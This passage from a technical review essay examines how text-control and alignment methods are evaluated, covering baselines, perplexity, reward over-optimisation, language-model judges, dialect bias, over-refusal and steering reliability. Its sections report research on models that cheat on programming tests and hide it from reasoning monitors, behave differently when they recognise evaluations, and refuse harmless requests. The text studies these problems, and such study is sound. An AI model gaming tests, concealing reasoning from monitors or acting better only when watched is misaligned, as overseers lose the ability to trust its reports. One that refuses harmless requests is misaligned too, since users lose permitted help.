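Lorandi and Belz could compare eight of their results with those in the original papers. Five of their scores were lower than the published ones and three were higher, and the two sets correlated at only 0.31. They attribute the differences to standardised conditions, which they say remove biases that had favoured the systems in the original tests.

The largest discrepancy probably has a different cause. On the neutral web prompts, DExperts scored 50.5%, compared with 95.4% in the original paper. Lorandi and Belz say they used the original settings, but they list the control strength $\alpha$ for DExperts as 0.0, which gives the experts no effect. Liu and colleagues had used 3.2 for positive text and −3.2 for negative text.

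We would also expect this score from a model without control. If a share $q$ of its texts is positive whatever the user requests, it succeeds on a share $q$ of positive requests and $1-q$ of negative ones. With equal numbers of each, the average is 50% for any $q$. All three classifiers gave DExperts almost exactly that score, so the result almost certainly reflects GPT-2 Large on its own, a possibility Lorandi and Belz do not mention.

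Without this comparison, the correlation for the other seven rises to about 0.74. Seven results are too few for a precise estimate, but the published scores seem to be a better guide than the original correlation suggests.

A similar doubt applies to Multi CTG, a system for combining attributes. It produced the right sentiment in 50.1% of texts, the right topic in 24.9% and both in 12.5%. With two sentiments and four topics, a system that ignored the request would score 50%, 25% and 12.5%. No cause is apparent from the published settings, but this result probably doesn't measure how well the method works either.

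Including unmodified GPT-2 in the comparison would have made both problems easy to notice. Lorandi and Belz also kept each system's original length limit, so DExperts and DisCup wrote at most 20 tokens while GeDi and the chat models could write 100. This difference in length affects several measures.

### Perplexity and a correction for rare words

Perplexity penalises unusual words even when they are appropriate. Lorandi and Belz therefore also calculated the syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR), which takes account of how common the words are:

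$$\mathrm{SLOR}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\left(\log p(S) - \log p_u(S)\right)$$

Here $|S|$ is the length of the text $S$, $p(S)$ is its probability under a language model, and $p_u(S)$ is the product of its tokens' probabilities without any context. SLOR therefore measures how much the context helps predict the tokens.

Suppose two sentences have ten tokens each. The first uses common words and has a log-probability of −30 in context and −70 without context. Its perplexity is $e^3$, or about 20, and its SLOR is 4. The second uses rare words and has log-probabilities of −50 and −120. Its perplexity is much worse, at about 148, but its SLOR is better, at 7.

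Perplexity and SLOR had a rank correlation of only 0.39 for sentiment control. Nearly all of the disagreement came from the chat models, and without them the correlation was 0.97. In the table, Falcon moves from last place on perplexity to fourth on SLOR, while the other systems barely change their order.

Lorandi and Belz attribute the difference to SLOR's correction for word frequency, but it may also come from averaging. If 99 texts have a perplexity of 20 and one has a perplexity of 200,000, the mean is about 2,020. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives about 22. SLOR is already on a logarithmic scale, so a few strange outputs affect its average much less. Liu and colleagues had found the same problem with perplexity in 2021. PPLM's average for positive text was 142, compared with 29 for GPT-2, and they attributed PPLM's poor result to occasional texts with extremely high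 perplexity.

Neither measure detects every kind of bad writing. CTRL scored best on both measures in the topic test, but only 8.5% of the three-word sequences in its output were distinct, compared with at least 59% for every other system. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a language model can rate it as fluent.

A model can also lose whole subjects with little change in its perplexity. Welbl and colleagues proved that if a filter accepts at least a share $\epsilon$ of a model's texts, it cannot raise the average loss per token (the log of perplexity) by more than $-\frac{1}{n}\log \epsilon$ on a document of $n$ tokens. For a 100-token document and a filter that accepts at least a quarter of texts, the limit is 0.014, or about 1.4% in perplexity. Such a filter could therefore reject most texts about women and hardly raise the perplexity.

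### Over-optimising a learned reward

Preference fine-tuning has the same problem when training exploits a reward model's mistakes. In 2020, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI found that as they optimised a language model against a reward model, people judged its summaries to be better at first and then worse, while the reward model's score kept rising.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this pattern systematically in 2022. Enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. It labelled comparisons, smaller "proxy" reward models learned from the labels, and the researchers optimised a language model against each proxy. The larger reward model's score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. For best-of-K sampling, the gain followed a simple formula:

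$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $a$ describes the initial improvement and $b$ the harm from over-optimisation. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the best result comes at $d = 2.5$, or 6.25 nats, and by 25 nats the gain is gone. Larger proxies and more comparisons generally reduced the harm. A KL penalty during reinforcement learning gave no better result at a given divergence, so it helped about as much as stopping earlier.

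Gao and colleagues presented their work as a study of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once it is used as a target. Their experiment is closely related to Welbl and colleagues' comparison of Perspective API with human raters, but RLHF researchers had already seen the problem for themselves in 2020.

Over-optimisation also occurs in DPO, which has no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues found a similar rise and fall with DPO in 2024. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during training, for example by making tests pass without solving the problem. A second model could often detect the cheating by reading the first model's written reasoning. When the researchers also used the second model's judgements as a penalty in training, the first model learned to cheat without mentioning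 it in its reasoning, and the second model was no longer a useful judge.

### Language models as judges

Language models can judge almost any property described in words, so they have replaced attribute classifiers in much recent work. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. But when they swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4's verdict was consistent only about two thirds of the time. They also found a bias towards longer answers and some signs that models favoured their own. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that models that were better at recognising their own text also preferred it more strongly.

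These biases can give a shared judge the same weakness as a shared classifier. In Karmakar and colleagues' test of adjustable objectives, Qwen models proposed, scored and judged the text, so any preference they shared could have helped the system at all three stages.

Language-model judges did make large comparisons practical. AxBench, published in 2025 by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, tested steering methods, prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts. A judge gives each answer from 0 to 2 points for expressing the concept ($C$), for relevance to the instruction ($I$) and for fluency ($F$). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

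$$O = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5. A zero on any measure makes the overall score zero, so an answer can't score well by repeating the concept and ignoring the question.

AxBench found that prompting and fine-tuning both outperformed the steering methods of the time, and Herbster and colleagues cite this result as a reason to doubt whether steering can restore alignment. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* reports that newer methods such as A-PSR do better than prompting on AxBench's score. But AxBench's three measures cannot detect most side effects, such as worse performance in mathematics or a change in social bias, and these side effects are larger overall for A-PSR than for prompting.

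### Precautions that survived and lapsed

Separate judges remain common. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the training examples and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. Herbster and colleagues used the same judge for honesty and coherence, but they also calculated how predictable the steered text was to the unsteered model and how similar it was in meaning to normal answers. These checks do not depend on the judge, but they treat the unsteered model's behaviour as the standard.

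Simple baselines also remain in use, and prompting is now one of the most important. Like the version of PPLM that only ranked complete samples, it shows how much of a result depends on the more complicated method. The DExperts result shows that a comparison should also include the uncontrolled model.

Human evaluation has declined from a main result to an occasional check. Welbl and colleagues tested their judge on text from the strongest interventions, where its mistakes mattered most. Lorandi and Belz used no human ratings, which they acknowledge as a limitation. In 2026, Xenos and colleagues asked people to rate steered answers and found that the judge's fluency scores correlated only weakly with the human ratings. Agreement measured on ordinary text is therefore weak evidence that a judge will work on heavily steered text.

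### Models that recognise a test

Early researchers worried about the classifier, the prompts and the number of samples, but had no reason to worry that GPT-2 might detect a test and write differently. The reasoning of recent models, however, sometimes includes a statement that the situation looks like an evaluation.

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, even a perfect judge can give a misleading result. Suppose the model behaves badly in 5% of ordinary cases but in only 1% of cases it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 1.8%. More samples would make this figure more precise but no closer to 5%.

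Activation steering is one way to investigate whether a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that suppressing internal representations related to being tested made some kinds of misaligned behaviour more common. This suggests that recognising the tests had affected the model's earlier results, although steering can also change behaviour through side effects.

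OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in a review, reports more signs that the model recognised when it was being evaluated. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. If the newer model recognises more of the tests, similar scores are weaker evidence that the two models would behave similarly in ordinary use.

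## Robustness: adverse prompts, unfamiliar text and long conversations

Even with a reliable judge, a test measures control only on the kinds of text it includes. Users write prompts that work against the control, use dialects that are rare in the training data, and talk to a chatbot for many turns. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers tested decoding-time control under all of these conditions and found problems similar to those that later appeared in aligned models.

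### Prompts that pull the other way

For the DExperts paper, Liu and colleagues collected 100,000 prompts from web text and had GPT-2 Large continue each one 25 times. They then picked out 5,000 neutral prompts, for which 12 or 13 of the continuations were positive, and 2,500 negative prompts, for which none were. The table gives the percentage of positive continuations when each method steered towards positive sentiment:

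| Method | Neutral prompts | Negative prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no control | 50.0 | 0.0 | 29.3 |
| PPLM | 52.7 | 8.7 | 142.1 |
| Anti-expert only | 60.7 | 4.4 | 46.0 |
| GeDi | 86.0 | 26.8 | 58.4 |
| Positive expert alone | 79.8 | 43.8 | 64.3 |
| DExperts, large experts | 94.5 | 36.4 | 45.8 |

DExperts may have had about as much influence on negative prompts as on neutral ones, despite the drop from 94% to 36%. On neutral prompts, it raised the odds of a positive continuation from 1 to about 17. If GPT-2 continued a prompt positively 3% of the time, multiplying those odds by 17 would give about 35%. Such a prompt would produce no positive continuations in 25 attempts almost half the time, so it could easily have ended up in the negative set. The calculation is rough, because DExperts changes the odds of tokens and not of whole texts. But it suggests that a fixed control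 strength multiplies the odds by a fairly constant factor, which is too small when the prompt makes a positive continuation very unlikely.

The positive expert did better on negative prompts when it generated text alone, but Liu and colleagues found that it tended to turn every continuation towards films. Steering from positive to negative was easier. DExperts continued positive prompts negatively 64% of the time, perhaps because it is easier to spoil a good start than to recover from a bad one.

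Activation steering has since done well in some comparable tests. Herbster and colleagues tested their honesty vector, developed with deceptive system prompts, on MASK, a test that pressures models to lie. The honesty score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 53.6% to 75.5% with their mirror method and to 81.2% with the method that moves activations to a fixed target. They also steered the impostors in a game where lying helps impostors win, and the opponents' win rate rose from 49% to 80% and 95% respectively.

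### Dialects and mentions of minority groups

A control can also reduce toxicity as intended and still damage harmless text of a kind its developers did not test. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four methods to GPT-2 Medium: further training on non-toxic text, PPLM, GeDi, and a filter that kept the least toxic of 10 samples. All four relied on the same collection of online comments labeled for toxicity.

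For every method except the filter, the researchers measured perplexity on existing tweets. It rose substantially on toxic tweets, as intended, but also on three sets of non-toxic ones: tweets in African American English, the same tweets rewritten in the English typical of white Americans, and tweets that mentioned minority groups with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the rewritten tweets and by 4.3 on those that mentioned minority groups. Stronger control widened the gap between dialects. Without control, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the African American English tweets as on the rewritten versions, and with strong control from GeDi it was almost 400 times as high.

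Crowdworkers then compared the controlled models' continuations with GPT-2's for 50 prompts in each dialect. All the methods reduced toxicity, but the workers rated the continuations lower for relevance, fluency and style when the prompt was in African American English. They preferred GeDi's text for staying on topic only half as often after these prompts as after the others.

Xu and colleagues trace the damage to two spurious correlations in the training labels. Annotators who do not know African American English often mistake it for abuse. Abusive comments often target minority groups, so words for those groups appear disproportionately in text labeled toxic. A classifier trained on these labels learns to treat the dialect and these words as signs of toxicity, and the decoder then avoids them.

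Higher control strength magnifies this error. Suppose a classifier gives a harmless phrase a 90% chance of being non-toxic in one dialect and 60% in another. At strength 1, the decoder favours the first version by a factor of 1.5. The factor rises to about 58 at strength 10 and about 190,000 at 30, GeDi's default. Xu and colleagues used a strength of 0.3 for their main perplexity comparison because the default gave nearly infinite perplexities.

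Some of the damage probably came from training on comments and testing on tweets, but that mismatch would affect both dialects. The crowdworkers may also have judged an unfamiliar dialect unfairly, as the annotators had, but the perplexity results don't depend on the crowdworkers' ratings and show the same pattern.

This warning came from researchers in the field. Dan Klein had co-written FUDGE, and Suchin Gururangan and Maarten Sap had worked on RealToxicityPrompts. Sap also co-wrote the DExperts paper, which acknowledges that toxicity classifiers overestimate toxicity in text by or about minorities.

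### Dialect bias in reward models

Preference fine-tuning replaced toxicity labels with human comparisons, but annotators can bring the same prejudices to both. OpenAI tested InstructGPT on RealToxicityPrompts and on two stereotype tests, neither of which covers dialect. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports a small improvement over GPT-3 in toxicity and no significant improvement in bias.

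Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested how dialect affects 17 reward models. They used a program to translate 1,843 standard preference examples into African American English and checked whether each model still gave the better answer a higher reward. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the fall was statistically significant for 12 models. In one example, a user asked for their partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model gave a refusal the higher score in the original English, but after translation it gave the higher score to the answer that gave out a PIN.

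All 17 models also gave higher rewards to the original texts than to the translations. But when Mire and colleagues used texts that people had written in both dialects, 11 of the 17 gave slightly or moderately higher rewards to African American English. Part of the apparent bias may therefore have been a response to awkward machine translation. The fall in accuracy also depends on the translated texts, so it should be treated with the same caution.

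In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) found that reward models gave higher scores to words found only in African American English than to words found only in standard English when the words were scored in isolation. But the models often scored complete reasoning problems lower when they were in the dialect, by amounts that varied with the task and the model. Current language models also still reasoned less well about problems in the dialect. Base models learned differently from the two dialects even before preference training, so better preference data alone would not remove the gap.

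In this case, alignment researchers did know about the early warning. Mire and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues on the weaknesses of detoxification, and Sap co-wrote both papers.

### Refusing harmless requests

Chat models can avoid harmful text by refusing a request, which creates a new way to fail on unfamiliar input. Someone who asks how to kill a frozen computer program may get a refusal because the question resembles one about violence, a failure researchers call over-refusal. *OR-Bench* (2024) measures this with 80,000 prompts, and adds 600 toxic prompts so that a model cannot score well by answering everything. Its first evaluation covered 32 models.

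Safety training can sharply increase over-refusal. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming wording. The original model refused 1.6% of them. Two versions with different kinds of safety training refused 41.2% and 36.4%.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, give an explanation close to that of Xu and colleagues. Harmful training requests also contain harmless phrases, and the model learns to refuse in response to these phrases as well as to the harmful content. If a phrase appears only in requests that the model should refuse, training does not penalize the model for treating the phrase as a reason to refuse. To address this, they take these harmless triggers into account when fine-tuning the model.

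In the dialect problem, many of the toxicity labels were wrong. Over-refusal can occur even when every label is right, as *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) emphasises, so more careful labelling would not be enough. Developers also need harmless examples that share the misleading phrases. The wording of the refusals matters too. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates each training response into a refusal statement and the reasons for it, and finds that the stock statement itself contributes significantly to false refusals.

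Alignment researchers seem to have rediscovered this problem independently. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) traces the observation to 2021 and 2022 work on chat assistants, and *Refuse without Refusal* cites a 2018 study of shortcuts in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. *Beyond Over-Refusal* also shows that the failure can appear partway through a conversation. In a language lesson, a model followed the user's earlier instructions and then refused a similarly harmless one.

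### Safety training and the first few tokens

Safety training can also affect mainly the first few tokens of a response. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared chat models with their base models on 330 harmful instructions, measuring the KL divergence between the two models' next-token predictions at each position in a harmful answer. The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, a pattern the paper calls shallow safety alignment.

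In a second experiment, the untuned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The model had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training could succeed mainly by making the model more likely to start with a refusal.

The RLHF objective does not itself require such shallow training. Suppose an answer has started badly, and the base model would then refuse only 0.1% of the time. If refusing at that point raised the reward by $10\beta$, a model matching the reweighted target would refuse about 96% of the time. But training may never reach this target. Qi and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers, and once nearly all of these open with a refusal, the model gets almost no training in recovering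 from a bad start. People who write examples for supervised fine-tuning also rarely start a harmful answer and then refuse.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves a related result for supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Language models tend to continue consistently with the text so far. When they do, the training gradient is small at later positions, and predictions there stay close to the base model's.

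FUDGE trained its predictor on prefixes of every length and applied it at every token, so it did not concentrate control at the start of the answer. Its training texts would still have to include answers that begin badly. Qi and colleagues' remedy was somewhat similar. They trained models on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, which extended the effect of safety training deeper into the answer and made the models more robust.

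Later researchers have found other ways to extend the effect of safety training further into the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains a model in stages and measures how strongly it suppresses each token of an unsafe answer. Between token positions 20 and 100, the average suppression was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. The model in *ShallowDefend* (2026) assesses a request before making a decision, and training mostly changes the assessment and the text around the decision.

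"Shallow" describes the model's output probabilities, but its internal activations can show a different pattern. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that signs of harmfulness in the activations became clearer as a harmful answer grew longer, particularly at the special tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that the evidence for shallowness comes from selected models and settings. That evidence does not show that post-training changes only a model's style.

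### Steering vectors that fail or reverse

A steering vector acts throughout the answer, but its average effect can hide failures on individual inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tests contrastive activation addition on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat model, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviour and personality. For each question, it compares the logits of the two answers with and without steering. Steering has worked in reverse if it lowers the logit of the intended answer relative to the other.

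Steering can have the opposite of its intended effect on many inputs even when its average effect is clearly positive. If it raises the difference between the logits by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, it will lower the difference for about 16% of inputs, assuming a normal distribution.

The study finds two geometric properties that predict which behaviours a vector can steer reliably. One is how well the training pairs agree on a direction. For each pair, we can calculate the cosine similarity between its activation difference $\Delta_j$ and the final steering vector $v$:

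$$\cos(\Delta_j, v) = \frac{\Delta_j \cdot v}{\lVert \Delta_j \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between a difference and the steering vector is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In the earlier two-number example, the differences (2, −1), (3, 2) and (4, 2) have similarities of 0.71, 0.96 and 0.99 to the steering vector (3, 1). Behaviours with a higher average similarity had larger steering effects and fewer reversals.

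The other property is how well the positive and negative examples separate along the steering direction. The study measures this by dividing the distance between the two groups' averages by their typical spread. When the groups overlap heavily, the vector represents the behaviour poorly.

Developers can calculate both measures before steering, which makes them useful warnings, but they don't provide an obvious fix. Most of the vectors had nearly stopped changing direction after 150 training pairs, so more data of the same kind would probably help little. Seven ways of writing the training prompts gave vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. The study concludes that a single direction is too simple to represent some behaviours, though its evidence comes from one model and short multiple-choice answers.

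*Look Before You Steer* (2026) looks for similar predictors for features from sparse autoencoders. It measures how crowded a feature's direction is by similar directions. In two layers of a 2-billion-parameter model, the absolute correlations between these measures and steerability ranged from 0.19 to 0.51, so even the strongest accounted for only about a quarter of the variation. How often features were active together did not reliably predict steerability.

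### Other languages and longer conversations

Changing the language of the prompt produces a pattern like the one Xu and colleagues found with dialects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* took vectors developed on English data and tested them on instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. With most methods, the answers still expressed the intended concept about as strongly as in English, but steering reduced relevance more than it did in English for 11 of the 13 methods, and fluency for 9.

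The difference of means raised concept expression by 0.31 points both in English and in the other languages. However, the loss of relevance grew from 0.27 in English to 0.61 in the other languages, and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. A test that measured only concept expression would have missed these losses. Prompting also lost some relevance, but its overall benefit was the same in the other languages as in English.

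Errors have more time to build up in long conversations because each reply becomes part of the context for the next. Herbster and colleagues tested honesty over 5 turns and compassion over 10, with an unsteered copy of the model playing the user. All three of their methods kept the intended trait throughout. But the fixed vector caused the most repetition of sentences and four-word sequences, and made replies less coherent as the 10-turn conversations went on. The mirror method caused the least repetition, and its level in the honesty test was about the same as that of an honest model without steering.

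Herbster and colleagues say that no earlier work had evaluated steering over several turns. That may be true of activation steering, but See and colleagues had already used six-turn chatbot conversations in 2019 to show how much repetition across replies lowered ratings. Steering researchers rediscovered both the problem and the need to test for it. The simulated users in the newer study make it easier to run more conversations, but they may tolerate or encourage repetition that would annoy a person.

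### Corrupted reward scores

Reward-guided decoding depends on a reward model that can misjudge unfamiliar answers, and choosing the highest-scoring of many candidates tends to select answers it overrates. Suppose a reward model gives an absurdly high score to 1% of answers. Best-of-K sampling would return one of them about 15% of the time with 16 samples and 47% with 64. The fall in accuracy that Mire and colleagues found on translated text suggests that unusual dialect is one source of such errors.

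Karmakar and colleagues analyse how sensitive the choice is to corrupted scores. If a decoder always takes the highest-scoring candidate, an error can change its choice completely once the error exceeds half the gap between the top two. With scores of 2.0 and 1.9, an error of just over 0.05 in each is enough. Their pairwise method responds more gradually. If no score is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, the share of probability that moves between candidates is at most

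$$\frac{2(N-1)L}{T s}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $N$ is the number of candidates, $T$ is the sampling temperature, $L$ is the steepest slope of the comparison function, and $s$ measures the uncertainty in the scores. With $N = 7$, $T = 8$, $L = 0.4$ and $s = 1$, an error of 0.05 can move at most 3% of the probability.

The drawback of this stability is that a rule that responds weakly to errors also responds weakly to correct scores. Choosing at random, for example, would be perfectly stable because it ignores the scores. The full system also divides the scores by their spread before comparing them, which can magnify a small error when the candidates are nearly tied.

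The main experiments don't test the theorem directly because they don't add known errors to the scores. The closest evidence comes from 125 prompts about harmful subjects. Average judged toxicity was 0.047 with the pairwise method and 0.089 with a version that declared an outright winner in each comparison. The confidence interval for the difference is 0.007 to 0.079. Karmakar and colleagues acknowledge that evasive answers may explain part of the difference.

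### Are separate controls easier to repair?

Supporters of decoding-time control can argue that its failures are at least easier to find and fix, since developers can replace one part without retraining the whole model. Liu and colleagues also expected users to train anti-experts for their own definitions of harmful language.

The argument for a separate reward model is strongest for inspection. Mire and colleagues could check for dialect bias by giving reward models paired texts and comparing the scores. After a chat model has been trained on a reward, researchers have to infer the reward's effects from the model's answers. But RLHF also uses a separate reward model during training, so developers can run the same check before they start training the chat model. Yang found that reward models treated isolated words differently from complete problems, so testing a part alone can also mislead.

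Replacing a faulty part helps only if the new part learns from better data. Xu and colleagues found the same bias in all four methods they tested, including fine-tuning, because all four depended on the same labels. Retraining a small expert may take minutes, but collecting fairer labels is slow and expensive for any method.

Whoever runs the decoder can remove any control that sits outside the model's weights. But Qi and colleagues note that later fine-tuning can also weaken safety training, even when the new data are harmless. A separate control may then be a useful backup. In one test by Herbster and colleagues, fine-tuning a Llama model on risky financial data lowered its MASK honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering with their honesty vector then raised the score to 74.6% with the mirror method and 79.4% with the fixed target, even though the vector came from the model before that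 fine-tuning.
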